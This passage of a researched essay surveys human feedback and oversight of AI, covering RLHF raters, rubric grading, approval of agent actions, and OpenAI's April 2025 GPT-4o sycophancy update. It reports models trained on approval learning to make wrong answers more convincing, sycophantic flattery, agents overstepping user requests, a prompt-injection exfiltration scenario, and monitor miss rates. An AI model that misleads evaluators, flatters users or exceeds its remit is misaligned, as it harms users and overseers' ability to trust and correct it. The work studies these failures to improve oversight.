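OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT to handle whatever customers asked for. In the best-known result, the company's contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons from each rater by asking for a ranking of four to nine answers instead of a single choice. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons, while ranking four yields six. The team averaged the loss over all the comparisons for a prompt, so a prompt with nine answers counted no more than one with four. When they had shuffled all the comparisons together instead, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because comparisons from the same ranking largely repeat one another.

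The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they all had the same ranking in mind and made independent mistakes, each would have been right about 84% of the time. If some of their disagreements came from differences in taste, they would have made fewer mistakes. A separate group who had neither supplied training data nor taken the screening test agreed more often, 77.3% of the time. High agreement is therefore poor evidence of skill, since people can also agree because they rely on the same easy cue.

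Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness separately from preference. On tasks where an answer should use only the text supplied, such as summaries, contractors found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. Most of the InstructGPT models also did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to draw out common falsehoods. But the 1.3-billion-parameter model, known for how much people liked its answers, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

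The instructions to raters may have contributed. The team asked them to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

### Errors that a confident tone hides

Raters may have to look up a factual claim to check it, and it is quicker to judge an answer by how it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of online workers to give 900 texts an overall mark from 1 to 5, and another group to record which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Refusing to answer lowered the overall mark most. Factual errors and misreported information from the prompt lowered it much less.

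The researchers then told several language models to write either cautiously or with authority. They hid these instructions from the workers and checked a sample of 300 texts for each kind of error themselves. The workers overlooked many factual errors, especially in the assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without any instruction about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. As Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, these "expert" counts are not a neutral standard, because the researchers were testing their own hypothesis.

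Asking about each kind of error separately did not remove the problem. When the researchers showed workers an answer to a different prompt, the workers rightly called it irrelevant. But they also reported more factual errors in it, although they were supposed to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They had probably formed a bad impression of the whole answer and marked everything down.

Overall marks and perceived assertiveness correlated at 0.68. This doesn't show which causes the other, but a reward model fitted to such marks could easily learn to reward confidence. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of perceived quality. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

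### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its errors harder for people to spot, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote.

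For the reading task, the team trained against two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. There were too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model. A pilot study had found that students wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. People judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, before and after training:

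| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended with an error rate above 50%, worse than random guessing.

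The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. Some of the model's wrong programs passed every test the students thought of. Training also made wrong programs harder to read, which pushed students towards relying on tests. In the reading task, the trained model was better at inventing plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

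As a check, Wen and colleagues also rewarded models directly for correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### How much of the effect came from a faulty set-up

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and published a critique on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage and that the policy received only the beginning of it. GPT-4o judged that this truncation left 86–88% of the examples without enough information to answer the question. With the policy usually unable to work out the right answer and the reward model unable to check it, training could mainly teach the policy to sound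 right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then re-ran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. To see which change mattered, they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, and the model learned little beyond guessing. Most of the gain therefore came from the full passages, which gave the policy and the reward model something to check answers against.

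Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unclear whether the corrected model's wrong answers, still 28% of the total, are more convincing than before. They also did not re-run the programming task. Its training code cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

Wen's team replied that they left the information out deliberately, because real raters often lack the time to check a long source. That is true of some rating jobs, but the paper presents its training as standard practice and does not mention the omission. I would therefore not use its figures to predict the results of an ordinary, well-run RLHF project. They are better evidence about projects in which the reward comes from somebody who can't check the answer. In those projects, approval can rise while correctness does not improve, and the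 people who approve are unlikely to notice.

### More time and help from an AI critic

If raters approve wrong answers because they cannot check them, giving them more time is an obvious remedy. The evaluators in both of Wen's tasks used nearly all the time they had, so a higher limit might well have helped, but the team did not try one. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers can find them.

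Several teams have tried giving raters help from a second model. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to write criticisms of summaries. People who saw these criticisms found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead them.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did the same for code from real use. People preferred the critic's comments to a human reviewer's in 63% of cases where the code contained a naturally occurring bug. The critic also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, which is a gain in correctness. The preference alone could have meant only that the critic wrote more persuasively, especially since OpenAI had trained it with RLHF. The critic also found hundreds of errors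 in ChatGPT's training data that raters had marked as flawless, mostly in tasks that didn't involve code.

The critic sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, so raters still have to check each criticism, though checking a complaint about a specific line is easier than searching the whole program. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

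*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compares ways of helping people verify facts in cases where an AI's confidence was no higher than 62%. Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning. Showing them two arguments for opposite verdicts seemed to reduce this overreliance. With the full display, raters reached 84–86% accuracy when the AI was right. But a display that helps raters accept correct verdicts also leads them to accept wrong ones, so its net benefit depends on how often the AI errs on the cases they see.

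### Raters who contradict themselves

More time and better tools help only if the rater has a settled view of the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have none. Survey researchers have long known that people sometimes answer questions they have never thought about, make up a preference on the spot from the wording, or read the same question in different ways. Ghafouri and colleagues say such answers are common for the value judgements that matter most in making AI systems behave as people want.

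Researchers removed the raters whose answers were most inconsistent from two RLHF datasets. The majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also flip some close votes, so the first figure probably overstates the effect of inconsistency. But random removal would not usually shift averages by 13 points, so the inconsistent raters seem to have leaned in a particular direction.

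The remaining ratings are not necessarily better, because a consistent rater can be consistently wrong. Removing people may also remove a group with unusual but real views, as the reliability weights described earlier may. Asking the same person the same question twice would help to identify such views, because a rater who gives the same unpopular answer both times probably means it.

### Rubrics: experts write the criteria and a model applies them

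An expert's time is too expensive to spend on tens of thousands of comparisons. For *HealthBench*, a test of health advice that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors instead wrote criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid in 5,000 conversations. They gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, then checks which criteria an answer meets, so the same criteria can be used to grade any number of answers without more work from the doctors.

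Suppose a user writes that her father's speech has suddenly become slurred, which may be a sign of a stroke. A doctor might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance at once | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells her to note when the symptoms began | +5 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | No |
| Suggests giving him an aspirin | −8 | Yes | No |

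The last item is a fault because aspirin can make a stroke worse if bleeding caused it. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available, which is 18 here. Answer A gets $(10 + 3 - 8)/18$, or 28%, and answer B gets $(10 + 5)/18$, or 83%. A comparison might well have favoured answer A, because it is easier to read and gives the user something to do.

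The division makes every conversation count equally, however many criteria the doctor wrote for it. An answer can score below zero on a single conversation, for instance if it uses plain language and recommends aspirin but never mentions an ambulance.

A drawback of adding up points is that good advice can offset dangerous advice. An answer that fits all four lines of the rubric gets 10 points out of 18, the same as one that only tells the user to call an ambulance. A doctor who considers the aspirin unacceptable would have to give it a much larger penalty, but *HealthBench* limits penalties to 10 points.

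The score also depends on the grader. If it misses the aspirin in answer A, the score rises from 28% to 72%. To measure how often the grader makes such errors, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with those of doctors on 34 criteria that doctors had agreed were important. The grader scored 0.71 on macro F1, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Doctors also disagree with one another, and the grader matched their verdicts better than the average doctor did in five of seven subject areas. The check did not cover the tens of thousands of criteria that apply to only one conversation.

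### Doctors who edit a model's answers

OpenAI also asked some doctors to write answers without help. These scored well below recent models' answers, although a rubric with many items favours long answers and a busy doctor may write a short one. Other doctors tried to improve models' answers. They succeeded with answers from late 2024 models but not with those from April 2025 models.

By this measure, expert edits had stopped improving the answers within about a year. However, doctors had written the criteria, so the measure still depended on their knowledge. This is a reason for a team with a fixed budget for experts to ask them what a good answer must contain before asking them to rewrite answers that are already good.

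### Training on rubric scores

A score that a program can compute for any answer can also serve as a training reward. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tried this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). A language model, rather than experts, drafted the rubric for each training prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. It sorted the criteria into essential points, important points, optional points and pitfalls. A second model graded answers from the model being trained against these criteria, and reinforcement learning raised the grade.

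The baseline policies were trained on a single overall mark from an AI judge that had no rubric. The best rubric-trained policy scored roughly 30% higher than these, in relative terms, on *HealthBench*. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the relative gain was about 7%. The GPQA Diamond result is better evidence of correctness, because *HealthBench* also grades by rubric and part of the gain there may come from learning to mention the sort of things rubrics list.

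Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In one, the grader checked each criterion separately and a formula added up the weights. In the other, the grader read the whole list and gave one overall mark, which generally worked better. The choice of criteria seems to have mattered more than the exact points for each. A grader that sets its own weights could also treat the aspirin as disqualifying, which a sum of points can't do. But the designer then no longer knows how much each criterion counts.

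## Experiments with people who approve an agent's actions

An approval takes effect immediately, unlike a rating. The argument for requiring approval is that a person will catch some of the agent's mistakes, so the two together will make better decisions than the agent alone. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on AI systems that give advice and leave the final decision to a person.

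### When two judges do worse than one

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$). On the measures the researchers chose, using only the stronger of the two would usually have been better.

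The loss came from tasks where people decided between given options ($g = -0.27$). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination performed better ($g = 0.19$). That gain is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. An approval is a choice between two options, so the result for decisions is the relevant one here.

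Relative skill mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), and when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse ($g = -0.54$). For example, Cabrera and colleagues tested two tasks in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They recognised fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. By that reasoning, a programmer's approval is most useful for commands that affect systems she knows better than the agent does.

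These averages don't weight errors by the harm they cause. An approver who refuses ten harmless commands and prevents the deletion of one customer database has a poor accuracy score, but her reviews may well be worth the time they take.

### Replies and a larger count

The loss may also depend on when and how researchers ran the experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022–23, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind that meta-analysis. In the typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practising or learning the right answers. Only 10 of the papers had conditions with feedback after each case.

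With feedback, the combination was slightly better than the stronger of the two alone ($g = 0.12$), and without it slightly worse ($g = -0.17$), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers ($g = 0.30$ with feedback and $-0.31$ without). Perhaps people can't tell a sound explanation from a misleading one until they have seen how some cases turn out. However, the 0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons and could also be zero. None of the studies gave feedback to one randomly chosen group and withheld it from another, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

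People who approve an agent's actions probably get little feedback on whether their decisions were right. A programmer who refuses a command never sees what it would have done, and the damage from a bad approval may not appear until weeks later.

In *AutoAnalysis*, published in October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the studies in the earlier count. People again did better with AI than without it ($g = 0.53$). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.35$). Combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of the task did better than others. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures are less certain than their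 margins of error suggest. Still, newer AI does not seem to have removed the shortfall.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with planted commands, described earlier, 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. The classifier behind auto mode, which reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

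Adding a human approver to the classifier would have helped little, because the testers rarely caught what it missed. Only 6 of their 143 blocks were of commands that the classifier had allowed. That is about 5% of the 116 commands it missed, whereas the testers blocked 15% of the commands it caught. Running a command only if both the classifier and the person allowed it would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

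Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fading attention would explain the drop. However, testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so unless the planted command was placed at random, part of the drop may reflect which testers were still being tested.

The 13.6% may not apply to every approver, because the testers were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product, and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Judging auto mode also requires knowing how often it blocks harmless actions.

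### What the classifier gets wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives error rates for an earlier version of the system. A fast filter checks each action that simpler rules haven't already allowed. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it before deciding. On 10,000 real actions from the company's employees, the filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless ones, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the full system could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

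In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, and the agent might overwrite the shared project history. The classifier has to infer whether the request covered the overwrite, which the user would know immediately.

Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action. Attentive people can therefore notice the kind of behaviour that the classifier sometimes lets through, although the paid testers seldom did. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

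Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, later attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and Anthropic then strengthened it. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks used deliberately malicious actions, so the rates aren't comparable with the 17% miss rate for overeager actions.

### Why approvers miss things

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestions, and to overlook what it fails to flag, even when better evidence is available. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flying task. Some students had an automated aid that was usually reliable but failed to announce certain events. They responded correctly to 59% of these events, even though the events showed on their instruments, while students without an aid responded correctly to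 97%.

People can also trust a machine too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, so the predictions did not improve their average performance. Telling approvers to be more sceptical could therefore lead them to trust an agent too little instead of too much.

A second problem is that attention fades when the thing to look for is rare. Norman Mackworth measured this in the 1940s by asking people to watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, a task modelled on watching a radar screen. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Repetition can have a similar effect even when people aren't tired, because they stop noticing a familiar message. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how developers make permission decisions, cites research that found this with security warnings.

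Loss of skill takes longer and is harder to measure. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the clearest measurements. It compares colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI, before and after the centres began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall.

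### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues draw on these effects to argue that as an agent does more of the work, the person overseeing it practises less and knows less about the state of the task. She is then least prepared to step in when something unusual happens, which is when her help is most needed. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". The person's careless approvals could then feed the training loop described earlier, in which the agent learns to produce plans that are easy to approve.

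The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment fits the claim that attention declines within a session, but a night's sleep might restore it. The colonoscopy study suggests that working with AI can weaken a skill, though those doctors used the AI as an aid rather than approving an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. They call this initial evidence, and the study did not measure whether people can recognise a dangerous command. To show lasting harm from overseeing agents, researchers would need to test the same people over months and compare them with similar people who worked without agents.

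The training loop the paper describes is conjecture. Its further suggestion, that agents could learn which failures an overseer is unlikely to inspect, also lacks a direct test. The nearest evidence for the loop is the experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier, in which rewarding a model for approval made its wrong answers more convincing. However, the people in that experiment judged finished answers rather than an agent's actions, and part of the experiment had a faulty set-up.

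The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, whereas people using an agent have to authorise a step in a plan that is already under way. But Claude Code usage gives the objection some support. Users approve nearly every command and still reject many plans, so they may be saving their attention for the decisions where it matters.

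Mitchell and colleagues list several remedies, including enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's. They also propose planting known errors in the agent's work, much as Anthropic did, and giving approvers who miss them a rest or retraining. A company could also protect its training data by discarding approvals from sessions in which the person missed a planted error. The paper acknowledges that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge employees.

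### Showing what an action would complete

Even an attentive approver can make the wrong decision if the approval request leaves out what she needs to know. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send that report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request doesn't show that the report contains the invoices, so nothing looks wrong to the approver.

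In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of presenting such requests. Eighty volunteers, 20 per interface, each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. The first interface gave only a short description of the action, and the second added details such as the exact file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of every step. The fourth gave the same facts as the log but briefly summarised their combined effect, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and the action would send it to the auditor.

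| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final change, from log to summary, saved about 5 seconds per decision, but its effect on unsafe approvals is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the summary, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The summary didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 of those with each interface.

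The benefit looks smaller when malicious requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 100 is malicious and people behave as they did in the study. Over 1,000 requests, replacing the short description with the summary would prevent about 3 unsafe approvals, but it would also take about 4.7 more hours and make people refuse about 58 more legitimate requests. That may be worthwhile for bank transfers, but hardly for edits that a programmer can undo. This calculation probably overstates the benefit, because people who rarely see an attack are likely to read less carefully than the study's volunteers, for whom half the requests were malicious.

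The summary also depends on a program that tracks where each file came from. In a separate test without people, that program detected 89% of violations. When the researchers let it block actions directly, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the program block clear cases and send people the cases where it lacks evidence. This would divide the work between person and machine, as the more successful combinations in *AutoAnalysis* did.

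### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

Researchers have also tested how people check an agent's work after it has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype described earlier. In the first, participants could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and read a record of every step. They still got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

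For the last study, the researchers built an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it ($g = -0.65$ for time), but their accuracy hardly changed ($g = 0.18$). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right ($g = 0.85$). In the earlier studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent's procedure was reasonable. But a reasonable procedure can contain one bad step, such as reading the wrong price, that an overview of the plan doesn't show.

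There is reason for caution about plan-level review. People have something more substantial to object to in a plan than in a single command, but a higher rejection rate doesn't show that they reject the right plans. In a study by He and colleagues, cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, involving users in planning did not help them to trust the agent appropriately.

Effort alone doesn't make oversight effective. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never made the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a good deal. They would have looked diligent in an activity log, so a company can't judge oversight by how much people click, read or test.

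### Fewer requests

If attention is limited, asking people for approval less often could improve their decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system which sends a person 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends 5, because the person will be approving by habit when a dangerous one arrives. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear approvers out.

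Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how selective a system could be. Suppose a person who sees every request catches 5% of the dangerous ones, while a person who sees only a few requests catches 17% of the dangerous ones among them. If a filter shows the person a fraction $f$ of the dangerous requests and lets the rest run, the person would catch $0.17f$ of all dangerous requests. This exceeds 5% if $f$ is above about 0.29, so even a mediocre filter would be better than asking about every request, provided that the number of prompts causes the drop in the catch rate.

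An experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry found no such gain, though over a much shorter session. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve or block every action. For a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and asked about the other 10, including all 7 unwanted ones. The first group blocked 59.6% of the unwanted actions, and the second blocked 53.9%. The filter reduced the total time from 142 seconds to 120. With only 18 actions, though, the first group may never have become tired enough for the filter to improve blocking.

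A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could choose to allow the action, forbid it or be asked each time. This group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who reviewed every action. People chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases. The rules themselves caused few of the failures, since somebody was asked about and approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

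Participants who set rules approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Part of that gap could be due to selection, because people who had forbidden a type of action were never asked about it. But if they had been asked and had refused every time, the approval rate would still have been 58%. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risks, although the experiment didn't test this.

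What counts as a mistake is also debatable. In the group that approved everything, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 35% let it read private messages. Yan counts the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many travellers would probably have been glad of it. Some approvals were therefore decisions to accept unrequested help, and better attention would not have changed them.

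## Deployed systems trained on their users' reactions

A company with a popular AI product gets far more human judgements from its users than it could afford to buy from raters. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. Tab, Cursor's code-completion model, handles over 400 million requests a day (Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, 2025). Programmers accept or reject Tab's suggestions, and people who use chatbots leave ratings, complain or ask again. But they do this for their own purposes, and most of the time they don't react at all.

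### From a click to a reward

Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose its designers want a suggestion only if the chance $p$ that the programmer will accept it is at least 25%. They can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. The expected reward for making a suggestion is then

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

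which is positive only if $p$ is above 25%. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be 50%, so these two numbers determine how many good suggestions the designers give up to avoid a bad one. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The training update has the same form as COACH's, with this reward in place of the trainer's feedback. It needs suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can train the next. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and programmers benefit by having fewer bad suggestions to reject. Jain gives no figures on whether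 they finish their work sooner.

The model also influences the data it will learn from. If it stops making a certain kind of suggestion, Cursor can no longer see whether users would have accepted it.

A chatbot's users rarely choose between two answers, so their ratings don't form comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta instead train a classifier to predict whether an answer will get a certain reaction, and use the predicted probability as the reward. To test how much accuracy is lost without comparisons, they took an existing set of comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair and labelled it "accepted" or "rejected". A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs.

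A follow-up message contains more information than a click. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, a model reads a complaint such as "Could you provide more details?" and rewrites the answer that prompted it. The team then uses the original and the rewrite as a comparison pair for DPO.

### Few people react, and they are not typical

Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. When Jin and colleagues had a model classify messages from a million ChatGPT conversations, only 1.25% expressed praise, while 26.5% asked for another attempt and gave some feedback. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tried to learn from people who give no feedback. They recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 paid workers. Using these recordings raised a reward model's accuracy from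 55% to 64%, but few users would want a chatbot to track their eyes through a webcam.

Users rarely praise a model, and the conversations in which they do are unrepresentative. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared prompts that led to praise with randomly chosen ones in two collections of real chats. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic in both. Some users praised the model for not refusing an inappropriate request, or to encourage it during a jailbreak. Liu and colleagues also found that training a model towards praised answers and away from criticised ones can make the model worse.

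They had more hope for the content of complaints, but using it helped only on a test with short questions, not on one with longer, more complex questions. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback works and that the usual way of evaluating it is at fault. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, a large model fixed the user's problem 89% of the time when it saw the feedback and 70% when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. Yet an AI judge often preferred the revision written without the feedback. When the large model fixed the problem only with the feedback, the judge still chose that revision just 34% of the time.

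That last figure is uncertain because a second AI judge decided which problems counted as fixed, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, on answers into which the researchers had inserted a known error, but the first judge still chose the corrected answer in only 55% of these cases. Similarly, the reward model in the earlier study preferred feedback-based answers to answers written from scratch 19% of the time, but 48% of the time when it could see the user's complaint. A judge that isn't shown what the user wanted will probably undervalue an answer that provides it.

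Some feedback applies to just one person. If somebody asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a company would not want its model to make every pasta recipe vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

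On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is much more detailed.

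OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added another, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

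A new reward can do this even if nobody touches the old one. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs reward a weight of 0.1, the frank answer leads by 0.7. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. (These numbers are only an illustration, as OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

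Before release, OpenAI put the update through offline tests, safety tests, hands-on testing by experts and an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version. The offline tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while but had no pre-release test for it. It gave the favourable offline and A/B results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

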